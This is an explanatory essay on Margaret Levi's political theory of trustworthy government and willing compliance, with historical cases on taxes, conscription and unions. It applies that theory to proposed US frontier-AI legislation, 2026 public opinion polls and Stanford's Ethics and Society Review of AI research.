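# Margaret Levi on AI, democracy and trustworthy governance

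## What makes a government trustworthy, in Levi's theory

Margaret Levi is an American political scientist who studies why people comply with governments by paying taxes, joining armies and following rules that burden them. She spent about forty years at the University of Washington before moving to Stanford, where she is professor emerita and, according to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Margaret Levi* page, co-director of the Ethics, Society and Technology Hub. Her field is comparative political economy, which applies economic reasoning to politics across countries and periods. Her main books are *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) on taxation, *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism* (1997) on military service, *In the Interest of Others* (2013, with John Ahlquist) on unions, and *A Moral Political Economy* (2021, with Federica Carugati).

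Very little of this work concerns AI. In *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs*, Levi (2019) listed the course of artificial intelligence among the matters on which societies have choices to make, along with climate change, immigration and bioengineering. The theory is about when taxpayers, soldiers and dockworkers willingly comply with burdensome demands.

### The conditions for willing compliance

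Levi's theory grew out of research for *Of Rule and Revenue*, a history of taxation from republican Rome to modern Australia. In Academic Influence's *How citizen disaffection can drive changes in government*, a 2020 interview, Levi recalled finding that the main obstacle to raising money was political, because people might revolt rather than pay. Some taxpayers in Rome and France killed the collectors. Levi had expected economic obstacles to explain why states raised money in such different ways. For example, a state without a port can't tax port traffic, and a state whose people live off the land can't tax wages. Force is expensive, so even an autocrat gains from subjects who pay without it.

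In *Trustworthy Government*, an essay for the journal *Dædalus*, Levi (2022) argued that to earn that willingness, a government must provide the goods and services it has promised, make and carry out its policies by fair procedures, and have the administrative capacity to do its job. That capacity includes being able to find and punish free riders, people who take the benefits of a common arrangement without contributing their share. Procedures are fair if they meet the norms of the place and time, so the theory can cover a Roman province as well as a modern democracy.

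In the podcast episode *Margaret Levi on Moral Political Economy*, Levi told the physicist Sean Carroll that her addition to the story was the punishment of free riders. In her theory, taxpayers watch each other as well as the government. Someone may think a tax reasonable and its collection fair, and still stop paying on learning that other people get away with paying nothing. Much of the effect of coercion is therefore to reassure people who are never coerced that their neighbours will pay too. In *A State of Trust*, Levi (1996) counted coercion as a signal of fairness, along with rules that apply to everyone, courts and elections in which today's losers can win later, and a role for citizens in making policy.

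The 1996 paper also emphasized reciprocity, which is missing from the later lists of conditions. People tend to resist officials who treat them as cheats, but when officials keep their commitments, people are sometimes honest even where inspectors could not have forced them to be. Levi cited unemployed people who reported extra earnings because they felt obliged to keep their side of the deal.

Levi calls this kind of willingness contingent consent. People comply provided that they see the government as trustworthy and see others doing their share. Her terms vary between works, but the logic is the same. In the 2019 chapter, she reserved "contingent consent" for volunteering and used "quasi-voluntary compliance" for willingly paying what the law requires anyway, while in the 1996 paper she applied contingent consent to taxes as well.

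### Round the circle

In the 2022 essay, these pieces form what Levi calls a virtuous circle. A tax authority, for example, performs well when it answers its letters, treats like cases alike and catches evaders. Good performance makes the government trustworthy, and citizens who recognise this pay their taxes with little enforcement. Levi calls their response behavioural trust, meaning trust that people show in what they do. Their money and cooperation leave the government with more to spend on services and less need to spend on enforcement, so performance improves and the cycle repeats.

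Leaders' motives are an outside factor that affects both a government's performance, since a leader can build up an agency or starve it of resources, and whether citizens see the government as trustworthy at all. In 1996 Levi pointed to leaders who had won trust by taking an ethical stand at some political risk, such as President Eisenhower, who sent federal troops to Arkansas. In the 2022 essay, Donald Trump is the opposite case, a president who mistrusted the government apparatus and made sure his voters did too.

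The same loop can work in reverse. A government short of money lets roads and public health services decay, citizens conclude that it can't deliver and withdraw support, and it then delivers even less. Levi argues that American campaigners for smaller government intended this. That claim about their motives is contestable, but an unplanned decline would feed itself in the same way. Unfair treatment can also start the decline. When police discriminate against people, those people have good reason to stop cooperating.

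Levi, Sacks and Tyler (2009), in *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs*, tested an earlier version of this loop on African survey data and found support for the idea that more effective and fairer government goes with a stronger sense of obligation to obey. But as Levi later acknowledged, they had only survey answers about willingness to pay tax, with no record of who paid. For the rest of the loop, from felt obligation to payment and from payment back to better government, Levi relies mostly on historical cases.

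### Why Levi does not ask for more trust

Levi distinguishes between trust, trustworthiness and legitimacy, which everyday talk about "trust in government" conflates. Trust is something citizens have, and may be wrong to have, while trustworthiness is a quality of the government. Legitimacy is popular acceptance of the justification for who holds power and what they do with it. A government can pay pensions on time and still lack legitimacy if enough people think its leaders gained office wrongly or reject the principles behind its policies. Levi treats trustworthiness as necessary for legitimacy, at least in democracies, but not sufficient.

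This matters for interpreting behaviour, because people can comply for different reasons. In the 2019 chapter's scheme, someone who finds the government neither trustworthy nor legitimate complies only under coercion. Someone who finds it trustworthy complies if it makes free riders comply too. Someone who also finds it legitimate complies without coercion or any assurance that others will, so legitimacy lets a government do less policing.

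Levi doesn't particularly want the public to be more trusting. In *Cooperation Without Trust?*, Cook, Hardin and Levi argued that a society can function well with little trust, because other arrangements make cooperation possible. Traders can deal with strangers when courts enforce contracts. An employer can give a worker great responsibility while monitoring the results. Distrust can even be productive. The American founders designed checks and balances because they were suspicious of government.

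The 1996 paper explains that safeguards work better than faith in good character because character is easy to fake, and a con man will pass up small gains to win the trust he means to betray. Levi preferred what the political theorist Russell Hardin called encapsulated interest, where the trusted party benefits from honouring the trust. A civil service that promotes people for competence and honesty gives its officials such an interest. In *An Interview with Professor Margaret Levi*, Levi (2025) also gave some biographical background, describing a childhood in the shadow of the Holocaust and McCarthyism, with anxieties about when "governments I trusted could become governments I feared".

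Scrutiny can also weaken trust. Levi grants that exposing a tax-evasion scheme may persuade the public that somebody is enforcing the rules, or it may show them how many people have escaped. *Cooperation Without Trust?* came out of a long research programme. A later volume from the same programme, *Whom Can We Trust?*, distinguishes the healthy scepticism that keeps officials responsive from a deep, widespread distrust that can break institutions.

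Levi is wary of surveys that measure trust in government. Answers to a general question about trust reflect feelings about the current president or irritation with the motor-vehicle office. The American graph of falling trust also starts after the Second World War. Levi suggests that if it started in the 1930s, the high trust of the 1950s might look like a temporary rise. She considers questions about particular agencies a better way to measure trust, and people's behaviour a better measure still.

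Behaviour can be hard to interpret as evidence of trust. In 1996 Levi measured trust by how little effort people put into checking up on the other party. But someone certain of betrayal also makes no effort, and the only sign of that distrust is that the two have no dealings with each other. The 2022 essay uses a simpler measure, compliance without undue coercion, and requires the observer to know the community. Otherwise, the observer may mistake a protest against one policy for distrust of the government in general, or tax dodging for distrust when the motive is greed.

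### Conscription in Canada

Military service is a hard test of consent because soldiers may die. Levi (1997), in *Giving and Refusing Consent*, started from a standard finding of military sociology that poor and unemployed young men volunteer more often than better-off ones because the army offers them a job. French-speaking Canadians were poorer than English-speaking ones, so if narrow self-interest drove enlistment, they should have volunteered at a higher rate. Levi notes that this applied especially in the Second World War, when the army offered paid work during a depression.

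In both world wars the reverse happened. Anglophones volunteered in high numbers and voted for conscription, while few Francophones volunteered and most voted against it.

Levi's explanation closely matches the conditions. The federal government had broken promises about bilingual education and respect for the French language. Francophones expected officers to give orders in English, which some of them did not understand. They knew they would lose any vote that split the two language groups, and they had no veto. They also rejected the justification for sending them overseas, because they believed the constitution allowed conscription only if an enemy invaded Canada. Anglophones, in turn, saw Francophones as free riders, and Francophone draft evasion and desertion enraged them during the conscription crisis of 1917.

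This is strong evidence against narrow self-interest as an explanation, but it does less to distinguish between the alternatives, because Francophones faced broken promises, had a constitutional objection and were less attached to Britain, all at the same time. Levi's own comparisons also show that bad treatment alone does not produce refusal. Black Americans in the Vietnam era and Irishmen in the nineteenth-century British army had plenty of reasons to feel badly served by the state, yet both groups volunteered in large numbers. In *Consent, Dissent, and Patriotism*, a review of the book, Tilly (2005) took up Levi's analogy between conscription and fire, in which many causes combine in one event and the analyst has to separate them afterwards.

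### The Australian tax revolt

In Australia in the 1970s, well-off people were avoiding tax through loopholes that the courts had allowed, while employers deducted tax from workers' wages before paying them. A narrowly self-interested person avoids tax when the gain outweighs the risk and otherwise pays, regardless of what others do. On this view, wage earners should have kept paying without complaint, because they had little scope for avoidance.

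Evidence of tax evasion undermined compliance more widely, and Australians who could hardly stage a tax revolt turned to political revolt instead, as Levi told Carroll. In 1983 they voted out the government and elected Labor under Bob Hawke.

Hawke reopened the bargain in 1985 with a draft white paper and a tax summit, which produced a reformed income tax but not a broad consumption tax (Tilley 2021). Levi describes the process as a sort of small constitutional convention. The government brought opposed groups together, under rules that gave each a hearing and kept the argument civil, and they renegotiated what citizens owed the state. Levi conceded to Carroll that some of it was "smoke and mirrors", but participants really believed they might change the outcome.

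This case is weaker evidence against self-interest than the Canadian one. Others had to make up the money that the rich avoided paying, so wage earners had a material reason to be angry. And a selfish taxpayer who sees others escape learns that the risk of getting caught is low. The case is more useful as an example of a government getting from the downhill loop back to the uphill one, though Levi is cautious about such repair. In 1996 she wrote that groups with a long experience of discrimination, such as Francophone Canadians and Aboriginal Australians, need much more than a summit. They need compensatory programmes and commitments that the government cannot get out of. Those programmes may look unfair to everyone else.

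### Dockworkers and distant strangers

Taxpayers and soldiers contribute to their own country when it demands it. Levi and John Ahlquist also studied when people will make sacrifices for strangers who can never repay them. They use the term "community of fate" for people who believe that they share a future and will make sacrifices for one another. The community is "expanded" when it includes distant strangers.

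They compared dockworkers' and truck drivers' unions in the United States and Australia. The unions had similar kinds of workers with mixed political views, but only some could get their members to make sacrifices for outsiders. In the 1930s, Chinese residents of San Francisco, Sydney and Melbourne asked dockworkers for help against the Japanese invasion of Manchuria, and the dockworkers refused to load ships. Australian dockworkers later acted against Dutch ships carrying ammunition to put down the rebellion in Indonesia, and in the 1980s dockworkers refused cargo to protest apartheid in South Africa. The dockworkers risked their pay, their jobs and sometimes jail, so narrow self-interest doesn't explain their actions.

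The successful unions delivered on wages, safety and job security, which any union leadership must do to survive. Levi also attributes their success to rules that dated from a formative moment in the union's history, and to leaders who followed them. Members voted directly on contracts and officers. They argued about everything, and learned to accept a defeat and raise the matter again later. When somebody announced that a ship was carrying ammunition to Indonesia, others could demand proof, so members had debated both the facts and the principle by the time they voted. Dockworkers' ability to physically stop a cargo also helped.

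Comparing similar workers in one sector makes it less likely that the members' prior politics explain the difference, though people may still join a union, or stay in it, because of its reputation. Levi presented the unions to Carroll as proof that such solidarity can happen. Extending it to more people is harder, because most have no comparable leverage. A community of fate is also not necessarily good, and in *Entwined Fates* Levi gave the Munich beer hall as an example of one that excludes and narrows.

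The 2022 essay applies the idea to governments. Levi gives them a second task besides making and carrying out policy. This task is engagement, which means getting informed input from citizens and letting them help solve public problems. Done well, engagement should make citizens willing to accept some sacrifice for a wider circle of people.

### Mistaken beliefs, conformity and fear

Levi doesn't dispute that citizens respond to the government they perceive, and that their perceptions can differ from the facts. The 2019 chapter reports research in which badly served rural people often trusted the government more than people with decent services did, apparently because they expected less. Expectations explained trust much better than the quality of the services did. Levi told Academic Influence that a sizeable minority of people seems impervious to information, which social scientists had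 long assumed would bring perceptions into line with the facts. She regards American resistance to COVID vaccination as an example, in which part of the public refused to believe an objectively trustworthy federal government.

Levi asks separately whether a government is trustworthy by measures that don't depend on opinion, whether people believe it is, and what they then do. She treats a gap between fact and belief as something to explain, whether by expectations, ideology or a deliberate campaign to spread distrust. That seems right as a research strategy, but it makes the theory less comforting for anyone trying to govern by it. If trust follows expectations, a government that improves its services may also raise expectations and gain no trust, which would stall the virtuous circle.

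Compliance doesn't always show trust either, since people may obey because their neighbours do or because they are afraid. Levi accepts that conformity can sometimes explain much of people's compliance, but different groups conform to different norms. Social pressure was strong in both English and French Canada, but it pushed in opposite directions. Conformity therefore doesn't explain why a group's norm favours compliance, which the government's record helps explain.

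Fear is harder to rule out as a motive for compliance. Levi looks for compliance where coercion is light, and checks the motive against sermons, editorials, proclamations and other surviving records. Volunteers for a war are good evidence by that standard, unlike workers whose employers withhold their tax. The method may fail altogether under a harsh regime. Levi cites work by the economist Timur Kuran, who argues that people's real views of such a regime become apparent only while they are overturning it. Legal mandates make motives harder to judge in democracies too, because Levi's research on military service found that conscription could increase both compliance and resistance.

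## When citizens accept rules that rest on expert judgement

Taxpayers can see whether a government mends the roads, but few people can check whether a vaccine or an AI system is safe, so most have to accept or reject someone else's judgement. In *Creating Trust and Trustworthiness in Digital Institutions*, a talk at Stanford's mediaX programme, Levi made four claims that bear on such cases. Trust in an institution grows out of citizens' dealings with it over something particular, so it isn't a general or inborn attitude. An institution can be trustworthy in some respects and not in others. Citizens' perceptions are based on more than reality. People's actions are a better measure of their trust than their survey answers.

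The published summary of the talk doesn't mention AI and gives no examples. In her 2022 essay, Levi uses the World Justice Project's rule of law index to illustrate the claim that trustworthiness has several dimensions. The Scandinavian countries rank high on almost everything, while the United States ranks high on some measures but low on criminal justice compared with its peers. An American could reasonably trust a court with a contract dispute and still distrust the police.

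### What COVID vaccination showed

Levi's closest evidence on a new technology comes from the pandemic, which the 2022 essay discusses. She expected people to follow advice on distancing, masks and vaccines more readily where they thought the government trustworthy, and she cites studies that found they did. Compliance was also higher where governments were objectively more effective. These are correlations, and in the United States party affiliation makes them harder to interpret. Republican voters trusted the federal government less, but they were also often less informed, and Republican governors imposed fewer strict rules for them to obey.

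The most detailed data Levi cites are from the COVID States Project, an academic consortium that ran online surveys of Americans. In its September 2021 report, 67% of respondents were vaccinated, 15% were unvaccinated but willing, and 18% were unvaccinated and resistant. The unvaccinated mostly gave reasons to do with risk, which Levi attributes more to poor communication than to misinformation. Distrust of the institutions and people behind the vaccine mattered too, but much less. Some people feared losing work time and pay.

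That ranking of reasons is a little awkward for a theory built on trustworthiness. If distrust was a secondary reason, reducing distrust of government would not have persuaded most of the unvaccinated. But the reasons overlap, because people who can't test a vaccine judge its risk partly by whether they trust the agency that approved it. A later survey in the series asked whom people trusted to handle the outbreak. Hospitals and doctors generally ranked near the top and social media near the bottom, with large differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Levi thinks people may lack confidence in the officials who interpret and apply science, rather than in science itself.

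The messenger therefore matters. Levi cites the political scientist Prerna Singh's comparison of smallpox vaccination in China and India, where people deeply distrusted anything from colonisers. China used messengers and messages that suited its culture and essentially ended the disease. India didn't eradicate it until the 1970s, after local religious leaders had joined the effort. In the American COVID studies, vaccine-hesitant Republicans responded well when Republican leaders urged vaccination and hardened their opposition when Democratic leaders did. Pharmacists, clergy and people's own doctors were also more persuasive than distant authorities. By Levi's standard, the American evidence is weaker than the smallpox history, because the study of party leaders measured whether people intended to get vaccinated rather than whether they did.

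Findings on vaccine mandates are mixed. Research by the economists Katrin Schmelz and Samuel Bowles suggested that compulsion could deter people who would otherwise have chosen to be vaccinated. Levi also reports more recent evidence that an American mandate could increase vaccination among the hesitant, though not among the resistant. Her source is an October 2021 *New York Times* article by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, which is early and rather thin evidence for a general conclusion.

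### The limits of technocracy

Levi doesn't conclude that the public should defer to experts. In her examples, too much trust in expert advice contributed to the Iraq war and to the deadline for withdrawing from Afghanistan, while too little led people to refuse vaccines that might have saved their lives.

The word "technocracy" dates from 1919, when the engineer William H. Smyth used it to mean rule by the people, carried out by scientists and engineers. Levi argues that the idea rests on three mistaken assumptions: that people always choose based on the best evidence and in their own interest, that experts can adequately forecast problems in a complex world, and that people can transfer their understanding of one field to another.

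During the pandemic, Levi was part of a National Academies advisory network in which many of the public health experts at first believed that a single message from the top would work for everyone. She traces this habit to impartial administration, a reform she otherwise supports. It was a cure for favouritism and corruption in American government, but officials then used it as an excuse to ignore differences between people. "Universalism is not the same as uniform treatment," she writes. A distancing rule can protect everybody equally while setting different requirements for a farming district and a crowded city.

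Levi acknowledges that tailoring has drawbacks. People outside an exemption may see it as favouritism, which creates new distrust. When American governments handed some welfare and education services to religious and other non-profit organisations, some groups were happier, but disparities grew and overall standards fell.

### Reading the polls on AI

A short search found no statement by Levi on AI regulation from 2024 to 2026. Applying her argument to AI rules is an inference from her general theory, and she might not accept every step.

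The three assumptions carry over fairly directly to AI. A developer that publishes a long risk assessment can't count on people to read it and adjust their views. Even insiders' forecasts are shaky. Amodei (2026), for example, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced only in the preceding few months that the industry must slow down. And knowing how to train a model doesn't qualify someone to decide how much delay in new medicines a society should accept for the sake of safety.

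Most Americans say they want AI to move more slowly. Hendrix (2026) collected five national polls from 2026 in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. The questions below are abridged.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% too quickly |
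| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | 12% stop, 43% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | Should companies stop or slow work on powerful AI "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or go faster? | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | 64% too fast |
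| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% too quickly |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls were about a week apart, yet their totals for stopping or slowing down differ by 22 points, far more than their margins of error. The most likely explanation is the wording, since Quinnipiac offered a delay with a purpose and an end point, while CBS offered only a change of speed. Party matters less than it did for vaccines. Democrats are more worried than Republicans, but most Republicans also said "too fast" in three of the four polls that reported results by party.

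Few Americans trust the government that would have to slow AI's advance. Gordon (2026), in *Governments Can Use AI to Repair Public Trust*, cites a poll by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that studies the civil service, in which 27% of Americans trusted the federal government in 2026, down from 33% in 2025. Gordon doesn't give the question asked or the interview dates. He also cites a Pew report from June 2026, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly.

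Levi objects that general questions about trust pick up feelings about the president. The public in these polls may therefore not be contradicting itself when it demands regulation but seems to trust nobody to regulate. People could dislike the administration and still accept a ruling from a competent testing agency, much as they may distrust Washington and trust their doctor. The polls on pace don't show whom people would believe if someone declared a model safe, or what they would give up for safety.

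Evidence from behaviour is harder to find, because AI rules have so far required very little of the public. Votes are one possible source, but a vote for a party is weak evidence of willingness to live with a particular rule. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy, told *Newsweek* that voters in the 2026 midterm elections had sent a message that they were "unhappy about AI", but those people were voting on many other issues too.

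Gordon's account of Evanston, Illinois, is closer to what Levi would look for. In 2022 the city received data showing that life expectancy in a mostly Black neighbourhood was 16 years below the city's average. Before publishing the figures, officials invited residents to scrutinise them and add what they knew. Residents were then generally willing to work with the city on the problem. This is one case, told by an advocate of the method, but it matches the lesson from smallpox about involving people early.

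### A current proposal against Levi's conditions

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an outline of US legislation on advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems (also called frontier AI). Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a halt to development as infeasible and undesirable, and proposed five principles instead. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

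- Developers would assess the risks whenever they began training a new model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control. The government could block a release or a training run.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
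- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. One option is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help to build its successors.
- The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In Levi's theory, willing compliance depends on a government that keeps its promises, decides fairly and can do its job, including catching free riders. Keeping its promises may be the hardest of these to demonstrate. Amodei says that good choices can make the risks very small, though never zero. The public would notice a cyberattack that a test missed but can't see one that a test prevented, so a regulator could work well for years and earn little trust for it. Disclosing incidents would give outsiders some record to judge, although Amodei would have companies share key sensitive information with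 evaluators or regulators.

The outline is stronger on procedural fairness. Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a "well-defined administrative process", so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports a different fairness objection from David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. He calls such rules "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb their fixed costs but the makers of small custom models can't. Levi's distinction between universal and uniform rules helps here. A law could hold every developer responsible for dangerous models and still reserve the expensive tests for the most capable ones, which are Amodei's main subject. That line is hard to draw, because safety advocates also worry about small models, especially ones that users can download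 and strip of their safeguards.

It is much less certain that the state has the capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different framework, under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a model, and developers could go ahead if it missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. The blocking power Amodei proposes would fix part of this, but it wouldn't supply the staff, and an agency that delayed models because it was short of people would soon look incompetent to both companies and the public.

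Licensed private testers could add capacity, but companies might then choose the most lenient one. Anthropic addressed this in an earlier framework, from June 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the framework included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, along with civil penalties for false statements and protection for whistleblowers.

Amodei's reasoning about free riders is close to Levi's. He writes that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public, and that only a legal mandate can secure universal compliance. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had criticized Amodei's September essay for comparing outside monitors at Anthropic to bank regulators, who are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. The November outline partly meets this objection, since it gives the government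 power to stop a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes further passages in which Amodei would keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had complied with the new law, and would let states pass stricter rules in most areas. California, New York and Illinois already have laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

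None of the five principles is about engagement, Levi's second task of government. Companies, officials and licensed experts carry out all five. The COVID evidence suggests that leaving citizens out is a practical weakness as well as a democratic one, because people who had no part in a decision may not believe the experts who announce it.

Karpf also points out that Amodei is worried about the race, but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Levi prefers safeguards to reliance on good character, and by that standard the law shouldn't depend on working out Amodei's motives. Amodei himself says nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

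### Firms are not taxpayers

Levi's main cases are about citizens who make sacrifices by paying taxes or going to war, whereas rules on advanced AI mainly bind a handful of companies. These rules burden citizens in some ways, such as by delaying access to useful products, but nobody has to persuade millions of people to comply. Citizens' acceptance matters indirectly, through elections and through whether they believe a regulator's assurance that a model is safe.

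The condition that others do their share is the part of contingent consent that applies best to AI developers. A developer that waits 60 to 90 days, the range VandeHei and Allen report for Amodei's waiting period, loses time to any rival that doesn't. It may think the rule is wise and the regulator fair, and still break the rule to survive. Anthropic's conduct is at least consistent with this. It has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait after training before a model may do research on improving future models, and it delayed the training of its next model from November to January. A company might well do a little alone and much more if the law bound everyone, though Amodei describes these steps as first moves towards the framework, not as the most Anthropic could do alone.

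The small number of AI developers also changes the problem. A tax system in which 95% of people pay honestly is a success, and one more evader makes little difference. With about five leading developers, a single defector could cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent, so high average compliance isn't enough. But five companies are far easier to watch than millions of taxpayers, and no tax office could place an inspector in every household. Companies outside American jurisdiction are harder to reach. For China, Amodei relies on export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, tighter security and limits on remote access to data centres.

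Amodei also thinks companies can push each other towards better conduct without a law. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its responsible practices attracted them, and he reports that rivals then take more interest in those practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz accepts the recruiting effect but objects that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into the race to superintelligence, when a company could set a good example from second place. The public record gives little reason to rely on voluntary restraint. The leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, and two months later VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

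### Trustworthy to whom?

The philosopher Eugenia Stamboliev asks when an AI system itself, rather than the institutions that govern it, deserves trust. In *A Democratic View on Trustworthy AI*, Stamboliev (2026) starts from Russell Hardin's idea of encapsulated interest, which Levi also uses. Most discussions of trustworthy AI emphasise accuracy, robustness, safety and lawfulness. Stamboliev accepts these as necessary but thinks they leave out power and representation. Algorithmic discrimination falls more heavily on women, people of colour and non-binary people, so a system may be safe for some citizens to rely on and risky for others. On her view, AI is trustworthy only if it demonstrably incorporates the interests of the people it affects, above all those of vulnerable groups.

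A model could pass every test in Amodei's outline and fail this one, because tests for biological weapons and loss of control don't measure discrimination. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which Gordon describes, shows how errors can hurt some groups more than others. The city launched it in 2023 to answer questions about business, housing and workers' rights. The chatbot reportedly told landlords that they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers, and employers that they could take a share of workers' tips. Both are illegal, and tenants and workers stood to lose from the mistakes.

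Hardin's idea is harder to apply to software than to people, though, because a chatbot has no stake in a tenant's welfare comparable to that of an official who can lose a job for betraying the tenant's trust. The city and its contractor can have such a stake if tenants can complain, sue or vote. Stamboliev's test may therefore depend on the institutions Levi studies, and also require somebody to check how a system treats the people with the least power to object, which safety testing alone doesn't do.

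## The Ethics and Society Review for AI research

Levi helped build a check of roughly this kind, though it covers research projects rather than finished AI systems. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) makes research funding conditional on a plan for handling the project's risks to society. Levi developed it with the computer scientist Michael Bernstein, the bioethicist David Magnus, the philosopher Debra Satz, and Betsy Rajala and Quinn (earlier Charla) Waeiss, whom she credits as the key players in putting it into practice. Her own remarks on the review are brief, so most of the detail comes from texts she signed with these colleagues.

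### The gap in ordinary ethics review

American universities already have ethics committees, called institutional review boards (IRBs), to protect the people researchers study. These boards grew out of scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment. Under federal rules, a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page quotes this passage as the reason for the ESR. Many boards also decline to review projects that study an algorithm rather than people.

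Even careful researchers can overlook problems that an IRB doesn't review. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, Magnus described a team developing wearable robotic devices. The team had thought through the risks to its volunteers but not the privacy problems likely to arise once people wore the devices outside the laboratory. Bernstein traced the idea for the ESR to an email about a rejected grant application, in which Satz distinguished risks to human subjects from risks to human society. Levi had been pursuing similar goals in the social sciences.

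The review's designers chose to tie it to funding because the alternatives came too late or reached too few people. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR*, the preprint of their main paper, that only people who already care about ethics use voluntary checklists and advice sessions. Some AI conferences require authors to discuss ethics, but by then the researchers have chosen their data and built their model. Almost every researcher needs funding and applies for it while the design can still change.

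### From statement to funding

The ESR's first partner was the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which awards grants to Stanford researchers. Applicants submit a short ESR statement with their proposal, in which they first describe the risks to the society where they expect people to use the research, to particular groups within it and to the rest of the world. They then give general principles for reducing those risks and the design decisions that apply them. Bernstein and his colleagues added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

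HAI judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel read each one. One knows the broad field and another brings a different perspective, perhaps from philosophy or anthropology. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. Every team receives the unsigned comments. The panel clears some projects at this stage and asks the other teams to respond.

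The chairs, who include Levi, handle the later exchanges, partly so that disputes don't damage relations between colleagues. The exchanges take one to two weeks, and the team's commitments become a written addendum to its statement. When the ESR is satisfied, it recommends the project and HAI releases the money. The panel can also recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision. HAI's executive leadership settles any case in which the panel and the researchers can't agree, under the revised instructions in Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*.

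Levi describes the process as "more of a collaborative than a compliance model". In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI's Negative Impact* (2021), she said that decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher, who should have good reasons for them and some strategy for reducing harm. The process is a little stricter than this suggests, since a researcher who rejects the panel's advice may lose the grant.

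When the panel reviewed a proposal for AI tutoring systems, one of the larger grants in the first year, it asked what would make the tutors useful to teachers rather than a replacement for them, and whether the data would include students from different backgrounds. It also saw a problem with training the system to keep students engaged over the long term. The system might learn to focus on students who were likely to stay anyway and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poorer.

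The researchers committed to designing the tutors on the assumption that a teacher would be in the room. They put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of representation and promised to test whether the system worked for diverse groups. They offered less on the third point because they were still researching how to avoid the problem, but they agreed to consult experts in educational equity. The panel approved the project.

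Other commitments were weaker. When asked about surveillance, a team developing workplace stress sensors explained how it would protect its data but didn't address what employers might do with a commercial version. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project. That may influence other researchers, but it wouldn't bind a company that copied the sensor.

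### The first-year evaluation

Bernstein, Levi and colleagues published an evaluation of the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021. In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. It asked all six large projects and ten of the seed projects to respond to its feedback, and three of those ten went through more than one round. The ESR eventually supported all 41 proposals.

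The evaluators sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals into 14 categories. These were the most common:

| Risk | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where panellists added it |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to the IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Too few perspectives in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use, meaning misuse by hostile or self-interested actors | 10 | 8 |
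| Harm to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

Panellists raised at least one new risk in 26 of the 35 projects, including 18 of the 25 they cleared without asking for a response. This is probably the study's best evidence, because it comes from the review documents and doesn't depend on anyone's memory or goodwill. It doesn't show that the added risks were serious, or that the cleared teams did anything about them.

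The survey went to the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects answered. All were willing to submit to the ESR again (95% confidence interval 87–100%), although 37% of those who didn't have to respond to the panel would submit again only if required. Of all respondents, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, with a wide interval of 37–77%. Among those who had a further exchange with the panel, 67% felt this way.

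The interviews suggest a smaller effect than the survey. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change to their project, and two of those changes were significant. Six expected the review to shape work that had barely begun. Five reported no change, and one had already collected the data the panel was asking about. Bernstein said he was surprised that the process had benefited the design of half the projects, but the survey question was about influence, and researchers can feel influenced without being able to say what they did differently.

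Sarah Billington, a civil engineer, described how the review affected her team's work on buildings that sense and respond to their occupants' well-being. The panel worried that employers could use the sensors to monitor staff. According to Stanford HAI, the team began considering new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research into how people want others to use their information.

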